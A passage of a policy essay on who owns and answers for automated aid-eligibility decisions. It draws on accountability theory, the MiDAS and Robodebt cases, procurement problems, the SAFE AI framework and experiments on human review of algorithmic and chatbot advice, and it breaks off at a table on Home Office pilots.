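The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) was about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it, rather than habitually blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. By that test, a clerk who forgot one question at the end of a long day of interviews has a better excuse than a manager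 who never asked how many blanks were in the records. *A Tech Blame Game*, an essay from NEBHE, a higher-education body in New England, warns that looking for a single culprit can also hide a fault in the whole arrangement.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers, as one of four barriers to accountability. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* illustrates this barrier with a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine had two serious software errors, a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than earlier versions, and no one person was responsible for all of these. Nissenbaum's other three barriers are habits and rules that make it easier to avoid being held accountable. People accept bugs as inevitable, so a lost record becomes a "glitch" that needs no further explanation. They blame the computer,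 as when staff tell a family that the system rejected them. And companies own software without accepting liability for what it does.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) revisits these four barriers for machine learning. Bugs are an even easier excuse with a learned model, because everyone expects it to make some errors. If an agency accepts in advance that its model will miss 30 percent of the households in need, it can blame each wrong refusal on the expected error and never look into the family's case.

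Thompson thought that the responsible people existed but were hard to identify, while Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes no one is responsible. The maker or operator of a machine normally answers for what it does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways that neither of them could have foreseen, so it would be unfair to blame either. One reply is that whoever decided to use an unpredictable machine can answer for that choice. Matthias's argument also applies to few of the tools that aid agencies use. Anyone who has the weights for a points score or an ordinary proxy means test can work out beforehand how it will treat a given family.

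Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. The headlines blamed human error. Elish uses the crumple zone to describe who takes the blame when there is a gap in accountability, not to explain why such gaps arise.

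A help-desk worker whose screen shows only "not eligible" is in a similar position, because the family can shout at her but not at the analyst. The comparison is inexact because Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly after highly publicised accidents, and a single refusal of food aid is unlikely to be one. She also says that they do not always form. The Therac-25 technicians escaped blame because months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the overdoses became public.

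An AIhub essay adds that the person blamed when an AI system fails also constantly does repair work that prevents most failures, and the AI gets the credit. In an aid programme, this person could be the worker who chases missing records before every distribution. Her managers would see few errors and conclude that the tool was reliable.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Two state welfare systems show how this plays out over years. Neither is humanitarian, but official inquiries examined both of them in detail.

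Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The $47 million system decided, among other things, whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and, when the two conflicted, sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the money in question. It used rules that people had written rather than a model trained on data. Innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

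MiDAS is best known for a 93 percent error rate, which comes from the agency's review of 22,427 fraud findings that the system made without any staff involvement between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency concluded that 20,965 of them were wrong. The 93 percent figure does not cover all of MiDAS's decisions, and most of its work was not about fraud. A wider review in 2017 found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reported that one cause was a fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the necessary information.

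The agency's managers had the clearest power to stop this. In autumn 2015 they said employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, which they could have required from the first day. By then they had plenty of warning. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases that April, and judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of non-fraud cases, according to the state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

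The judges could not have stopped it, because a judge rules on one person's case and has no power over the software. Some cases were dismissed before a ruling. A lawyer told FOX 17 about clients who took time off work and travelled to a hearing with their documents, then learned that their case was over. A dismissal helps the claimant, but nobody then has to defend the method to a judge. Claimants could not challenge the method either, since a second audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

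In its reply to a 2023 audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still blaming "the aging computer system" for "tremendous challenges". It also wrote that MiDAS "was programmed to allow for a stop payment" when it received conflicting information, but did not mention who had ordered the programming. This is very close to what Nissenbaum meant by blaming the computer.

### Robodebt in Australia

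Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was cruder than MiDAS. It compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not produce payslips to explain a difference, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as real earnings.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging would record her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, and the scheme would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. In a 2021 judgment on a class action, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

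The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 on who knew what. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 still said no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of a review tribunal ruled that individual debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, so no court had to rule on the method, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but the Commission found that the departments misled his office. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded that averaging was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft.

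Ministers and the heads of two departments could have stopped the scheme at almost any point. According to the Commission, they let it continue because the government had already counted on the savings and senior officials were unwilling to give ministers bad news.

"Many hands" is too lenient a description of Robodebt. Thompson allowed ignorance as an excuse, but some of the officials involved had read the legal advice. The Commission identified individuals and, in a sealed chapter, referred several of them for possible civil or criminal action. Identifying them took a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, and the referrals came more than three years after the scheme had ended. Matthias's responsibility gap does not apply to Robodebt, because anyone could have worked out by hand how averaging would affect a seasonal worker.

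### Suppliers and contracts

Decisions are harder to trace when a company runs part of the process. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) examines how aid organisations acquire AI systems, using 70 interviews with people in aid, government, universities and business. Its publisher, Access Now, campaigns for digital rights, and most of the interviewees are anonymous, so the report is better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often they do.

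Secrecy limits what an agency can find out and what it can pass on. Staff at aid organisations, including some of the most influential ones, told Coppi that contracts and non-disclosure agreements often made it hard to deal with the risks of updates that went beyond a system's original scope. If a supplier will not explain how its software identifies possible duplicates, the agency cannot tell a family why it is under suspicion. The agency may also be unable to tell the family if the supplier has explained this in confidence.

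An independent audit could get around some of this secrecy, but the vendor has to agree to one, and many agencies are not well placed to insist. None of the organisations that Coppi consulted had an official procedure for buying algorithmic systems, and most searched product specifications for keywords to find the products that needed a closer look. The problem of many hands can therefore already be present before the software is used. People who had worked on technology contracts described a box-ticking exercise in which each side trusted the other to have assessed the risks and nobody checked that an assessment existed.

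Software also changes after the agency has signed the contract. An agency that refuses an update may lose the service, so refusing is hardly an option if its records are in that system. Coppi gives the example of Karim, a chatbot that a start-up had developed for displaced young people in Lebanon. The company renamed itself Cass and the chatbot Tessa, and an American eating disorders charity adopted it. Tessa gave scripted answers until Cass added generative AI in an upgrade, and then it began giving users potentially harmful ones. Cass said the contract allowed the upgrade, but the charity's leaders said nobody had told them about it and they would not have approved it. It is still unclear which of them was responsible.

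A new version of a registration database's software might double the number of families flagged as possible duplicates, even though no one at the agency decided that it should.

Agencies sometimes acquire AI tools as part of a larger contract. The Irish Department of Justice acquired Microsoft's Copilot chatbot this way, in a contract for cloud-based customer service, so it never assessed the chatbot in a separate tender. When a human rights group asked for a data protection impact assessment, the department could not produce one. The justice minister said the chatbot had first been tested internally, but when outside experts repeated the test, most of the answers were wrong or misleading.

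Better contracts would help. In *Suggested foundations for a digital service framework in the algorithmic age*, Coppi recommends clauses that settle who owns the data and models, assign liability for errors, let the client leave safely and make suppliers disclose their use of AI. Coppi also calls for remedies for the people affected. The framework sensibly divides the work among procurement, IT, legal, programme and data protection teams, but this risks leaving each team watching only part of the problem. It does not specify which team would put a wrongly refused household back on the list, a task that needs a named owner.

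Small organisations cannot negotiate such clauses. Their staff often open personal accounts on free versions of commercial tools and accept whatever terms the company offers. Coppi also doubts that careful buying can protect people's rights where the law does not. This is a particular concern in aid because UN agencies have legal immunity.

Experts disagree about how much harm suppliers have done so far. Some of those Coppi interviewed said the humanitarian sector had recorded no concrete harm from AI, and others replied that nobody was keeping track. The weighted indexes in Uganda and Mauritania, like the criteria in Rwanda and Niger, were simple enough to run without a specialised supplier. Dependence on suppliers is probably a bigger problem in the registration databases and identity checks that feed these tools.

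### Is a formula easier to inspect than a caseworker?

Defenders of formulas can argue that responsibility is also lost when people decide. A caseworker may favour relatives, take a bribe or dislike someone, and leave no trace of it. The WFP evaluators' concerns about community selection suggest that this danger is real. A formula gives the same points for the same facts, and a written rule commits the agency in advance to a standard that outsiders can hold it to.

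This argument works when the agency publishes the rule and keeps its records. Rwanda's criteria were fully public, so a refused family could check each one. If Household A's formula had been posted on a notice board, the family could have added up its points, got 8 and asked why the agency had 5. The missing disability would have been found in minutes. To answer the family, the agency needs to have kept the family's data as they stood on the day of the decision, along with the version of the formula and the threshold it used.

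Robodebt gives some support to the argument too. The system had applied the same averaging to everyone, so once the government conceded in a 2019 test case that one such debt was invalid, it could hardly defend the others. Proving that hundreds of caseworkers had each been unfair would have taken far longer. But that uniformity also let one bad rule affect hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a bad caseworker can harm only the people on their own list.

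The argument fails if the formula is secret, because a family that cannot see the weights is no better able to check the result than if a caseworker had decided in private. The full indexes in Uganda and Mauritania were secret. The agencies' fear of fraud is reasonable, since a family that knows a disability is worth 3 points has a reason to claim one.

A formula moves much of the discretion to the people who design it rather than removing it. Their choices affect more families than a caseworker's do, and fewer people notice those choices. In the Lebanese experiment, the choice of method determined the outcome for most households. No caseworker has that much influence, and a family that checked its own score would not have learned about the three other scores it might have had.

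Favouritism can also get in through the data. A clerk who wants to help a friend can record a disability that does not exist and add 3 points to the score. This is the same favour a caseworker might do, but it looks more objective. Learned models can also reproduce prejudice from before the programme began. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that computer systems often pick up their bias from records of biased human decisions. Publishing the model's weights would not necessarily reveal this bias, because a trait that looks neutral, such as a district, can stand in for an ethnic group.

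It is also unfair to compare a well-documented formula with a caseworker who writes nothing down. A caseworker who overrides Household B's score can record the debt as the reason. A supervisor can then check whether one worker's overrides keep favoring the same village or clan.

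## What does it mean for a named person to own an eligibility decision?

A person owns an eligibility decision if she could have decided differently and has to answer to the family for what she decided. In practice, she needs five things:

1. authority to decide otherwise, including against the score;
2. access to the information about the case;
3. enough time to use that information;
4. a duty to give the family reasons;
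5. a record that links her to the decision.

The named person needs authority, information and time to make the decision herself, and the duty and the record make her accountable for it. An agency can easily provide some of these without the others. A supervisor who can overrule any score but sees only a 5 next to Household A's name cannot tell that one member's disability was left out. A caseworker may know the family well but lack the authority to change the result.

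The authority also has to be usable. If overriding the system takes three signatures and a call to the capital, and nobody in the office has done it for a year, the caseworker has formal authority to decide differently but can't use it in practice.

### A clerk, a manager and a committee

Suppose a clerk sees a household's name, its score and a suggested result, and clicks "approve". The software logs her user name with the decision. But she cannot see the registration interview, and her only other option is to send the case to a supervisor, who usually sends it back. She has almost no control over the result and is easy to blame for it, much like the operators in Elish's crumple zones. She could own the decision if her screen showed the full record, she could change the result, and she had time to phone a family whose disability box was blank.

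A manager who signs a list of 5,000 names has plenty of authority but too little time to consider each one. A four-hour afternoon would give him just under three seconds per name. Giving each household one minute would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. A bigger problem is that the list contains only the households that will receive aid, so he could read every line carefully and never come across Household A. He owns the list as a whole, so he can explain why it has 5,000 places rather than 6,000, but not why a particular family is missing.

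Committees such as those that selected households in Niger may know the families and have time to discuss them. But they are weak at giving reasons, because each member can say that the others outvoted her. A committee can also reach a decision that its own reasons contradict. Suppose three members consider whether to override Household B's score because of its debt. They agree to override it only if the debt is real and stops the family from buying enough food.

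| Member | Is the debt real? | Does it stop the family buying enough food? | Override the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If Household B asks which of the two points it failed to prove, the answer is neither. A committee can reduce this problem by assigning each case to one member, who writes down reasons that the majority accepts and brings the family's reply back to the group. That member is then responsible for answering the family, but the committee keeps the authority to decide. If agency staff can later remove names from the committee's list, as they might when verifying it, one of them has to own those removals.

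### Four kinds of owner

A programme has at least four things to own, and each owner can correct different problems, though an agency may give only one name when someone asks who is responsible for targeting.

| What the person owns | Who might hold the role | What the owner can put right | What the owner cannot put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eligibility rule | The manager who approves the criteria, weights and threshold | An omission, such as debt, that excludes every household like B | A mistake in one family's record |
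| The tool | The manager in charge of the software | A setting that treats a blank box as "no disability", or a faulty update | A bad rule that the software applies correctly |
| The individual decision | A caseworker or field supervisor | Household A's record and refusal, and B's refusal if she may override the score | The same problem in other families' cases, or a shortage of places |
| The appeal | A reviewer who did not make the decision | A refusal that the decision owner got wrong and will not change | Errors that affect families who never appeal |

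Suppose Household A's complaint reaches the tool owner. He changes the software so that clerks can no longer leave the disability box blank. Families that register next month will benefit, but Household A's record still has the blank, and the decision to refuse it aid still stands.

Conversely, a caseworker might override the score for thirty families in debt, like Household B, each time with good reason. A different caseworker then refuses the thirty-first family. The first caseworker had enough evidence to show that the formula should include debt, but she needed a way to get that evidence to the rule's owner.

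If a budget cut then raises the threshold above Household A's corrected score, the household's caseworker can explain the new refusal but probably cannot change it. The rule owner has to answer for the new threshold, and he may say the donor is responsible.

In a small office, one manager might own both the rule and the tool. Giving one person both the decision and the appeal is harder to justify, because she would be judging her own work.

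### The case for a named caseworker

The argument for giving each decision to a named caseworker starts with facts missing from the data. Nobody had recorded the disability in Household A, and the formula for Household B did not include debt. An agency can add questions, but each one lengthens every interview, and a registration form cannot record an illness that begins the following week. A caseworker will not automatically know these facts either, so she has to visit or at least phone the family.

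Someone then has to weigh the facts. The family next door to Household B may have a smaller debt but also a disabled child, and there may be only one place left. A formula can account only for facts its designers anticipated, which justifies letting a caseworker depart from the score. But her decisions could still be worse than the formula's on average, and the studies of targeting methods described earlier do not settle whether they would be.

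Neither of these premises strictly requires a human. A language model could read a note about Household B's debt and suggest how much the debt should count. The argument for a person depends more on a third premise, that an agency owes people reasons from someone who can act on a reply. Suppose a caseworker tells a family that it did not qualify because two of its adults can work, and the mother replies that one of them broke his leg in June. A caseworker with authority can reopen the case, while a help-desk worker can only repeat the reason. The agency could let software reopen cases too, but it would still need a person to answer for the result if the software got it wrong again.

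This third premise is a moral claim that someone could reject. A hungry family may prefer a more accurate formula to a better explanation, and an agency that spends less on caseworkers can buy more food. The best reply is that these families usually have no other agency to turn to and cannot vote this one out. Talking to someone with power over the decision may be the only influence they have. How much accuracy or food an agency should give up to provide that influence is a question of values.

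The fourth premise is that an error without an owner is less likely to be corrected. This empirical claim is plausible because correcting an error takes work that people tend to leave to someone else. But officials who had the authority to stop Robodebt left it running, so having an owner is not enough if the owner faces no consequences for ignoring an error. A convincing test would randomly assign refused households to a named caseworker or a general help desk, then have independent reviewers check how many wrong refusals each arrangement corrected.

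The four premises favor different people. Someone close to the family can more easily find and weigh missing facts, but acting on a reply and correcting an error require power, which the people close to Household A did not have. The argument therefore supports giving more authority to staff who meet families, but not putting a caseworker's name on decisions she cannot change.

### The sector's guidance on individual decisions

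The clearest call for individual ownership is in *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a beginner's guide that the Humanitarian Leadership Academy published in May 2026 with expertise from Data Friendly Space. It recommends making a named human accountable for the outcome of every AI-informed decision. "If no one owns it, no one will catch it when it goes wrong," the guide warns. This is the strongest form of the fourth premise, and the guide gives no evidence for it.

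The academy's other advice covers several of the five conditions. It recommends that reviewers have the knowledge and authority to act on what they find, that the tool be easy to override, and that people affected by a crisis have channels to contest decisions about them. The academy is less convincing when it claims that acting on a flawed finding is always worse than spending time on checking. That may be true of one important report, but with 5,000 households, an agency has to spend time checking every result, including the many that were right.

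The recommendation covers "AI-informed" decisions, so an agency could conclude that it does not apply to a fixed points score. That would exclude much of current practice. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve write in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that AI already "determines who receives aid", but the four joint operations of UNHCR and WFP described earlier used indexes, categories and committees. A family refused aid because of a points score needs someone to answer for the decision as much as a family refused because of a learned model's output.

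### SAFE AI

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a much longer set of rules published in the same month, sets out how an aid organisation should decide whether to use an AI system, and then how to design, buy, test and monitor it. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, developed the framework with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, and the British government funded it. The framework includes rule-based systems among the types of AI an organisation might choose, so an agency could apply it to a fixed formula.

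The amount of work depends on which of three risk tiers a system belongs to.

| Tier | Uses of AI | Typical time needed | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Baseline | Internal, advisory and easily reversed, with no direct influence on decisions about people | 1 to 2 days | Short impact assessment and record |
| 2: Enhanced | Influences targeting, prioritization or operations, with human oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full impact assessment and record, technical checks, some design work with communities |
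| 3: High-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | As for tier 2, plus full design work with communities, continuous monitoring and probably outside specialists |

An eligibility tool could fit either tier 2 or tier 3, because it influences targeting and also affects access to aid. The examples in the companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), do not make clear which tier applies. Tier 2 includes a tool that scores households' vulnerability and underestimates the needs of disabled people, while tier 3 includes a system that decides who gets life-saving assistance. Caseworkers' reliance on an AI score to rank protection cases appears under tier 1. But *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* tells organisations to choose the higher tier when in doubt, which would put most eligibility tools in tier 3.

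The main record is the Transparency Card, which describes the system's purpose, risks, data, test results and monitoring, and how people can challenge decisions. Organisations should publish it before the system goes live and update it after every incident. To test whether the card is accessible, McElhinney and colleagues propose asking if a frontline worker could share it with someone during a routine conversation.

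The framework also requires a named owner for the system rather than for each decision. This person is called the "single responsible owner" in one table and the "senior responsible owner" elsewhere. The owner has authority to pause, modify or shut down the system, and their name, role and contact details should be visible on the published card. Before launch, technical and programme leads must approve the system and record what counts as acceptable performance. The team that built the system should not also sign off on its use.

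Household A could therefore find a real person's name on the card. Of the four kinds of owner, that person is the owner of the tool. She could switch it off for the whole district, but this would not put Household A on the distribution list.

Other parts of the framework apply more directly to individual decisions. Unless an error would do little harm, staff should treat the system's output as a recommendation for a human expert to evaluate. Contracts with suppliers should ensure that staff can override or correct results in practice, and that logs exist for investigating disputes. According to the framework, suppliers' appeals processes are often open only to the staff who use the software, not to the people affected.

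For tier 3, McElhinney and colleagues suggest that staff write a brief justification whenever they accept or override the system's output. This improves on the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's advice to document every override, because a busy caseworker has a reason to agree with the tool if only overrides create paperwork. The rule would also create a record of each decision, although it does not include telling the family who made the decision or showing them the justification.

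The framework's rules on incidents come closest to putting a family back on the list. Incidents include any output that someone acted on and that proved materially wrong, with real consequences for the people affected. Household A's refusal seems to qualify. For tiers 2 and 3, staff should notify the responsible owner within 24 hours, and she should protect those affected, possibly by reversing decisions, before she investigates.

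This could work for an occasional serious failure, but it would not suit ordinary selection errors. In the invented district where the tool missed 1,200 households in need, the owner could face 1,200 incidents, each with its own log entry, investigation and report. She would need other people with the authority to correct individual cases.

SAFE AI is voluntary and gives no certification, and organisations that follow it still approve and monitor their own systems. A second phase is meant to add independent audits. Until then, donors are best placed to enforce it, and McElhinney and colleagues urge them to build its requirements into their funding. They suggest that donors ask for evidence that caseworkers actually override results, as well as written rules allowing them to.

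### Objections to naming an owner

Naming the person who refuses a family food can put her in danger, especially if armed groups are active or she lives in the same settlement as the family. The agency could instead identify her to the family by a role or staff number, such as "caseworker 14", and keep her name in a restricted file. The family could still reach the same person, and the agency would still know who decided. McElhinney and colleagues recommend pseudonymised feedback channels for community members who might face reprisals, and a staff number would apply the same idea to employees.

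Using a staff number instead of a name gives a caseworker little protection in a small settlement where everyone knows who made the home visits. Moving the caseworker to a phone line in another town would be safer but less personal. The leader of a local aid organisation told a SAFE AI meeting in June 2025 that communities often prefer face-to-face contact, according to McElhinney and colleagues. SAFE AI's rules could also conflict. Under them, the published card should name the system's owner, but an agency should not proceed with a system that materially increases risks to staff if it cannot prevent that increase.

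Bribery and favouritism are harder to deal with, because the authority to override a score is worth money to anyone whose score is too low. One remedy is joint sign-off, in which a second person must agree to each override. It helps only if the second person reads the file, and it delays help for families with good cases. An agency could limit the delay by letting one caseworker correct facts she can document, such as Household A's disability, and requiring two signatures only for judgements, such as how much Household B's debt should count. It could also assign cases at random, so that families cannot choose a caseworker they know.

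Even honest caseworkers will disagree. One may see a debt as a reason to override the score, while another sees it as a hardship that almost every family shares. An agency can measure this disagreement by giving two caseworkers the same fifty files and comparing their decisions. It can then write guidance on the cases where they differed. It could also make decisions more consistent by allowing overrides only within two points of the threshold. Household A, with 5 points against a threshold of 6, would still be eligible for an override. But Household B, with a score of −2, would not, and overrides exist for households like B. Some inconsistency is unavoidable if anyone is allowed to consider facts that the formula leaves out.

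Staff turnover is a more practical problem. A caseworker on a six-month contract may be gone before the family replies, and the cuts at UNHCR suggest that many posts will disappear. Attaching ownership to a role solves part of this, because the caseworker's successor takes over the authority and the duty to answer. The successor also needs written reasons, because she was not part of the earlier conversations. McElhinney and colleagues recommend checking, at every scheduled review and immediately after any relevant staff change, that a system's owner is still in post. Open cases need a similar check so that they are handed over when a caseworker leaves.

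A named owner can also become a scapegoat. When a newspaper reports that a disabled child went without food, managers may blame the caseworker whose name is on the file. The five conditions offer her some protection. If she had three seconds to look at the case or no power to change the result, she did not own the decision, and the inquiry should examine whoever designed her job. The agency can also accept institutional liability, which means that it, not the caseworker, compensates the family. The caseworker still has to explain her decision and help correct it. Without this protection, she may well follow the score every time, because nobody will blame her for agreeing with the system.

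The most serious objection is that caseloads are too large. In the invented district of 10,000 households, spending twenty minutes on each would take about 3,300 hours, or more than eight weeks for ten caseworkers. One compromise is to require individual ownership only of adverse decisions, but this saves less time as the budget shrinks, because more households are refused. With 4,000 places, there would be 6,000 refusals and 2,000 hours of work. With 2,000 places, there would be 8,000 refusals and nearly 2,700 hours of work.

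The cost of caseworkers' time may be proportionate to what agencies might spend on the technology. McElhinney and colleagues cite industry estimates from May 2025 of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough external check of an AI system. If a caseworker cost £20 an hour including overheads, 2,000 hours would cost £40,000. But the agency would have to pay for caseworkers again in every round of selection, and external checks also need repeating.

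Naming owners only for adverse decisions has two other drawbacks. Nobody would have to explain why a family received aid, which makes favouritism easier to hide. An agency could also avoid naming an owner by leaving a case "under review" instead of refusing it. To prevent this, the agency could treat any check that makes a family miss a distribution as an adverse decision, with a named owner from the day of the missed distribution.

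Some agencies will still not have twenty minutes for each refusal. They could have a senior manager own the refusals as a group and tell families that nobody has examined their cases individually. Families could then ask a caseworker with authority to look at their case. This gives them less than individual ownership would, but it is more honest than putting a caseworker's name on 6,000 decisions she did not have time to make.

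## Does human review catch a system's mistakes?

Human review catches some of a system's mistakes, but reviewers also accept wrong results and reject right ones. AI policies often call for a "human in the loop", a person who checks or can override a system's output before it takes effect. Published experiments on aid workers reviewing the results of eligibility tools are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from state services and from charities that help people apply to them.

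### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. In an omission error, staff miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, they act on wrong advice despite evidence against it.

A caseworker visits Household A, whose record leaves out a disability. She makes an omission error if she sees a wheelchair by the door but doesn't ask about it because her screen shows no disability. She makes a commission error if she refuses aid to a family because the screen lists two adults able to work, even though a doctor's note in the file records that one of them has a broken leg.

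The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which staff who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even when it is right. A caseworker can accept the tool's error in one file and reject its correct result in the next, so the two problems do not cancel out. According to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people rely on a tool too much when they are short of time or the task is complicated, and rely on it less after seeing it repeat a mistake.

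A signature does not show whether a reviewer spent twenty minutes on a file before agreeing with the tool or clicked "approve" without reading it. Agreement rates are not much more informative, since staff might agree with a tool 99 percent of the time because it is excellent or because nobody checks its output. Michigan's unemployment fraud findings were often wrong even when staff had played some part in them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that laws restricting only "solely" automated decisions give agencies a reason to add a person who approves everything.

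### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent experiment on caseworkers, reported in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 Los Angeles charity caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could vary the number of wrong ones from none to 21.

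The chatbot's suggestions helped on average. Unaided caseworkers got 49 percent of the questions right. Caseworkers whose chatbot was 53 to 73 percent accurate got 57 percent right, and those whose chatbot was at least 96 percent accurate got 76 percent right.

But the caseworkers were poor at catching the chatbot's mistakes. On the questions that the researchers sometimes paired with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38 percent of the time without a suggestion and about 18 percent of the time with a wrong one. On easy questions, which about three-quarters of unaided caseworkers got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds. Many people presumably gave up a correct answer they would have reached on their own. The two-thirds figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from only four questions.

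Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot scored 65 percent, though copying its answers would have given them a score of 100 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They seem to have trusted the chatbot to a fixed degree rather than judging each suggestion.

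The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done with the policy manual open. Caseworkers might also stop using the chatbot in an office. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that usage tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

### Workers who corrected the score

Earlier evidence from child protection is more encouraging. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool for staff who take calls about possible abuse or neglect. It used county records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff then decided whether to send an investigator. The county later found that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the data, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families.

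De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident to study whether staff noticed the wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could see the county's records and had heard what the caller said, so they had some basis for doubting a score. However, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study did not test how staff would react to wildly wrong scores.

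*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could also consult a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

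Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to information outside the score, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. They simulated this comparison because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide.

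The child protection workers probably did better than the Los Angeles caseworkers because they had information the tool lacked. An aid worker who has met Household A is in a similar position, unlike a supervisor who sees only its record. But an aid agency would struggle to arrange a team discussion for every family. The trial also measured children's health rather than how many wrong scores the teams caught.

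### How review changes the number of errors

Suppose a tool is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and staff review every case. They correct 30 percent of the errors but wrongly overturn 2 percent of the 9,000 correct results. This fixes 300 errors and creates 180 new ones, leaving 880 wrong decisions, only 120 fewer than before.

Let N be the number of cases, E the number the tool gets wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers correct and w the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn. After review, the number of wrong decisions is

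E(1 − c) + w(N − E)

Human review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In this example, the system produces nine correct results for every error, so the share of errors that reviewers correct has to be more than nine times the share of correct results that they change to wrong ones.

The same reviewers can therefore improve the results of a poor tool but worsen those of a good one. The first row of the table uses the invented district from earlier, where the tool left out 1,200 households in need and included 1,200 that were not in need.

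| Tool's errors in 10,000 cases | Fixed by reviewers | Created by reviewers | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 720 | 152 | 1,832 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| 300 | 90 | 194 | 404 |

An agency that switches to a more accurate tool should therefore test its review process again. The 2 percent rate may also be too low. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers answered about 27 percent of the comparable questions wrongly even after seeing a correct suggestion. Most of those questions were hard, and a caseworker with a family's file would probably do better, but a rate of even 4 percent would make the review in the second row harmful.

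At ten minutes a case, the 10,000 reviews would also take about 1,670 hours, or 14 hours for each net error removed. The agency could instead review only the cases where errors are most likely. If half of the 1,000 errors were in 2,000 files with missing data or scores near the threshold, reviewing those files would fix 150 errors and create 30, the same net gain of 120 with a fifth of the work. Like limiting overrides to scores near the threshold, this would help Household A but miss Household B.

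The totals also count every error as equally serious. If staff review only refusals, any new errors they make will give aid to households that don't need it. Those errors still use up places, but they are less harmful than refusing a hungry family.

### The Home Office pilots

A tool that summarises a case is harder to review than one that gives a score, because the summary affects what the reviewer reads. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the two British pilots mentioned earlier. One tested summaries of interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other tested policy search.

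| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
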